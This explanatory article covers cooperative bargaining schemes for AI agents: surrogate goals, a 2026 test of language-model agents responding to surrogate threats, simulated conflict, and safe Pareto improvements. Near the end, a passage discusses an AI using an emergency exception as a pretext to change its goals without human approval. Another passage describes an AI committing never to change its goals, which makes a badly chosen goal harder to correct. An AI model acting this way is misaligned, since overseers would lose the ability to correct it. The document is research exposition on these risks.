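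The threatener can now demand 30 by threatening to make a platinum sphere. The agent is as likely to pay as before, so the threatener loses nothing by changing its threat. If the agent refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, the owner loses nothing.

Surrogate goals are meant to prevent the harm, not the extortion, so the owner still loses the 30 whenever its agent pays. The owner must also make the sphere threat slightly more attractive than the original, or the threatener has no reason to switch. If it is much more attractive, more agents will make threats. If the new goal makes threats less profitable, threateners might punish the owner for adopting it, and Baumann points out that they would aim the punishment at the original goal.

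This balance is hard to find when the owner doesn't know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, a problem Baumann (2019) models formally in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 10 by carrying out the original threat, and the other half would lose only 6 because they care less about their reputation. If carrying out the surrogate threat would lose them 9, only the first group would switch to it. If it would lose them 5, everyone would switch, but the first group's loss would also be halved, so they may make more threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats private information as one of two key obstacles.

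### Do surrogate goals help after a mistake?

Surrogate goals limit the harm from a mistake if the mistake sets off the surrogate threat. Suppose the threatener's program carries out that threat by making a sphere whenever it detects a refusal. A false alarm, a failed payment or a wrongly suspected bluff then produces nothing worse than a sphere. In the earlier example, a target that tried to pay still suffered the harm 2.98% of the time. A surrogate goal would remove that whole loss.

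However, a threatener may keep its original weapon ready, perhaps for use against targets without surrogate goals, and that weapon can still go off by accident. If the misfire rate is 1% and one misfire in ten sets off the original weapon, a threat to do 10,000 units of harm still does the target 10 units of harm on average. A threatener that has not heard of the surrogate goal, or thinks it is a trick, will still threaten the original goal. A surrogate goal also does not help when there is no threat to redirect, as when the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter.

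Baumann suggests that surrogate goals might also help if a fault makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goals. If preventing platinum spheres outweighs everything else the AI cares about, the faulty version will mostly make spheres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had considered a similar patch, thought it would fail because an AI that really wants to prevent spheres has reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the AI could commit not to change its goals again. This would make the surrogate goal more stable, but also make a badly chosen one harder to correct.

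Safer threats may also become more common, for example because making a platinum sphere is legal and killing someone is not. Without a surrogate goal, a target that tries to pay loses about 32.4 per threat on average when the threatened harm is 100, with 29.4 in payments and 3 in accidental harm. With a surrogate goal it loses only the 29.4, so it ends up worse off if threats become more than 10% more frequent. When the threatened harm is 10,000, the target loses about 327 per threat without a surrogate goal, and threats would have to become 11 times as frequent to cancel the benefit of adopting one. Surrogate goals therefore make most sense when the threatened harm is much larger than the demand.

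### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

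In the simplest method, the researchers used a prompt to explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one. They also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers.

Another method split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it translated any surrogate threat into the corresponding ordinary threat. In the third, which did not mention surrogate goals, it responded to the translated threat. The separation matters because a model told that the threatener will only burn money may be less likely to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond to a surrogate threat as it would to the corresponding ordinary one.

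Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse.

The researchers also checked for side effects by testing 1,216 situations in which someone's money might burn without anyone having made a threat. An agent with this surrogate goal should not, for instance, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

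| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three separate steps | 1–5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's results. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

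The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long out of date, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably detect and translate threats better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with them.

A bigger gap is that the experiment included no threatener. It shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might call the police or run its own advertisements, and the equivalent response to burning money is less clear.

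### Simulated conflict

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that benefits everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They looked for new instructions that people could give to representatives who play a game for them. The instructions had to leave everyone at least as well off, without anyone having to predict how the representatives would play.

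Another example is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In Fearon's $100 game, a fight is worth an expected $30 to each player, while drawing lots with even odds is worth an expected $50.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. A player with a true 50% chance of winning does better by simulating the war than by fighting it, as long as the simulation gives it more than a 30% chance. This 20-point margin comes from the $20 cost of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for error. But both sides might trust a model that is wrong by more than this. If the model gave the same player a 10% chance, that player would expect $10 instead of the $30 from a real fight. The loser of a simulated war may also decide to fight anyway unless something binds it to the result.

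In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose a version that needs only promises that others can later check were kept. For example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free sea route, and each can claim it with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. Before acting, they agree on what to do for each combination of choices, sometimes using a coin toss or another random draw. They then write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time.

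| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

If both countries write "navy", they go to war only half the time and otherwise share the route. Every payoff in the paper game is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so each country has the same incentives as before. If they had instead agreed to share the route every time both wrote "navy", writing it would carry no risk. Both would then do so and get 2 each, and a country that had expected to win 5 would be worse off.

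This agreement is a clever answer to the worry that less harmful conflict invites aggression, but it works only if something prevents the countries from cancelling the war together. If both write "navy" and the coin lands on war, both would rather cancel the war and share the route than fight. If they expect to do so, the paper game no longer discourages them from writing "navy".

### When agents would accept such a scheme

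Even if a scheme would benefit everyone, an agent might refuse to join because it fears that others will bargain harder. The agents might also clash over which scheme to use.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, address both problems for agents that bargain through programs that can read each other's code. Each program follows its original plan unless the plans clash. It then lists less damaging outcomes that it would accept, and if the two lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, every agent is willing to use a program that guarantees each of them at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse.)

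In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 on average in a war. Each country's least favourite efficient outcome is for the other to get all the territory, which leaves it with 0. A guarantee of 0 is modest, but much better than the average of −50 from war. An agent can safely offer this fallback because the opponent gets no more from it than it would by giving in completely.

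The proof assumes that the agents commit without seeing each other's commitments, can read each other's code exactly and know how much everyone values each outcome. It also assumes they are certain that their willingness to renegotiate won't make anyone bargain harder against them.

The scheme is "safe" only under the last assumption, that the agents' original plans stay the same. Suppose each country can have an even split, worth 50, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the other would give in to a demand for everything. If a clash means war, worth −50, demanding everything is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average, so both accept the split. If the scheme replaces war with a fallback worth 0, the same demand is worth 60. Both countries then demand everything and get nothing, when without the scheme they would have had 50 each.

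The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda discusses which promises an agent would need to make before others joined the scheme. The agent could promise to make the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part. A stricter promise is to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. An agent that raised its demand from 50 to 60 for everybody because it expected most others to join would keep the first promise but break the second. The Center has not settled whether the second is necessary. Checking that an agent had kept it would require knowing what the agent would have demanded if it had expected no help from the scheme.

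The agenda also acknowledges that the 2024 paper's main program needs revision. The program offers its fallback even to opponents that have become more aggressive, so they have little to lose by becoming so.

### Early commitments that rule out later remedies

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own. It worries that developers or early AI systems could make this impossible before then, most simply by committing to a demand that nobody can later change.

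The agenda suggests that surrogate goals might work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that will receive a surrogate goal tomorrow can make reckless demands today, because it doesn't yet care whether anyone makes a platinum sphere. Others may refuse to redirect their threats if they suspect it has done this.

A sensible safety rule might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. But if a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the rule would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal to limit further harm. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human, and argues that this would add very little risk. However, a system could wrongly conclude that its overseers were dead, or use the exception as a pretext for changing its goals.

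The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. In its experience, models have mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements. It also wants to persuade AI companies to preserve the option of using these improvements where doing so takes little effort, which seems reasonable even if the theory later needs major changes.

Many of these schemes depend on agents being able to prove their commitments, but the same ability makes threats more credible and so more tempting to make. A tool that lets the target prove it has a surrogate goal might also let the threatener prove that its punishment is automatic. The Center hopes to advance cooperative commitments faster than coercive ones, but it may be hard to build a verification tool that works for only one kind.

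### Which measures address which errors

Most of these measures affect what agents believe or how they bargain. If a weapon goes off by itself, the main protections are better engineering and a second check that can still stop it.

| Measure | Errors it addresses | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and advance notice | False alarms caused by tests; accidents that look like attacks | Faulty weapons; lost notices; false excuses |
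| Accident reports backed by compensation | Mistaking an accident for malice; careless threateners | Harm too great to repay; disputes over who complied |
| Second checks before retaliation | False alarms and misfires that the check can still stop | Real refusals that the threatener caused by misjudging the target; errors that fool both checks |
| Forgiving strategies | Feuds that begin with one error | A single devastating error |
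| Collaborative game specification | Different models of the same dispute | Mistakes in the shared model |
| Tiered commitments | Incompatible commitments | Misfires and false alarms; lasting disagreements about fairness |
| Surrogate goals | Mistaken or misjudged punishments that now fall on the surrogate goal | Accidents with the original weapon; threateners that don't know about or believe in the surrogate goal |
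| Simulated conflict, paper games and renegotiation | Incompatible demands; misjudging whether an opponent will give in | Accidents outside the bargaining; large errors in a shared simulation |
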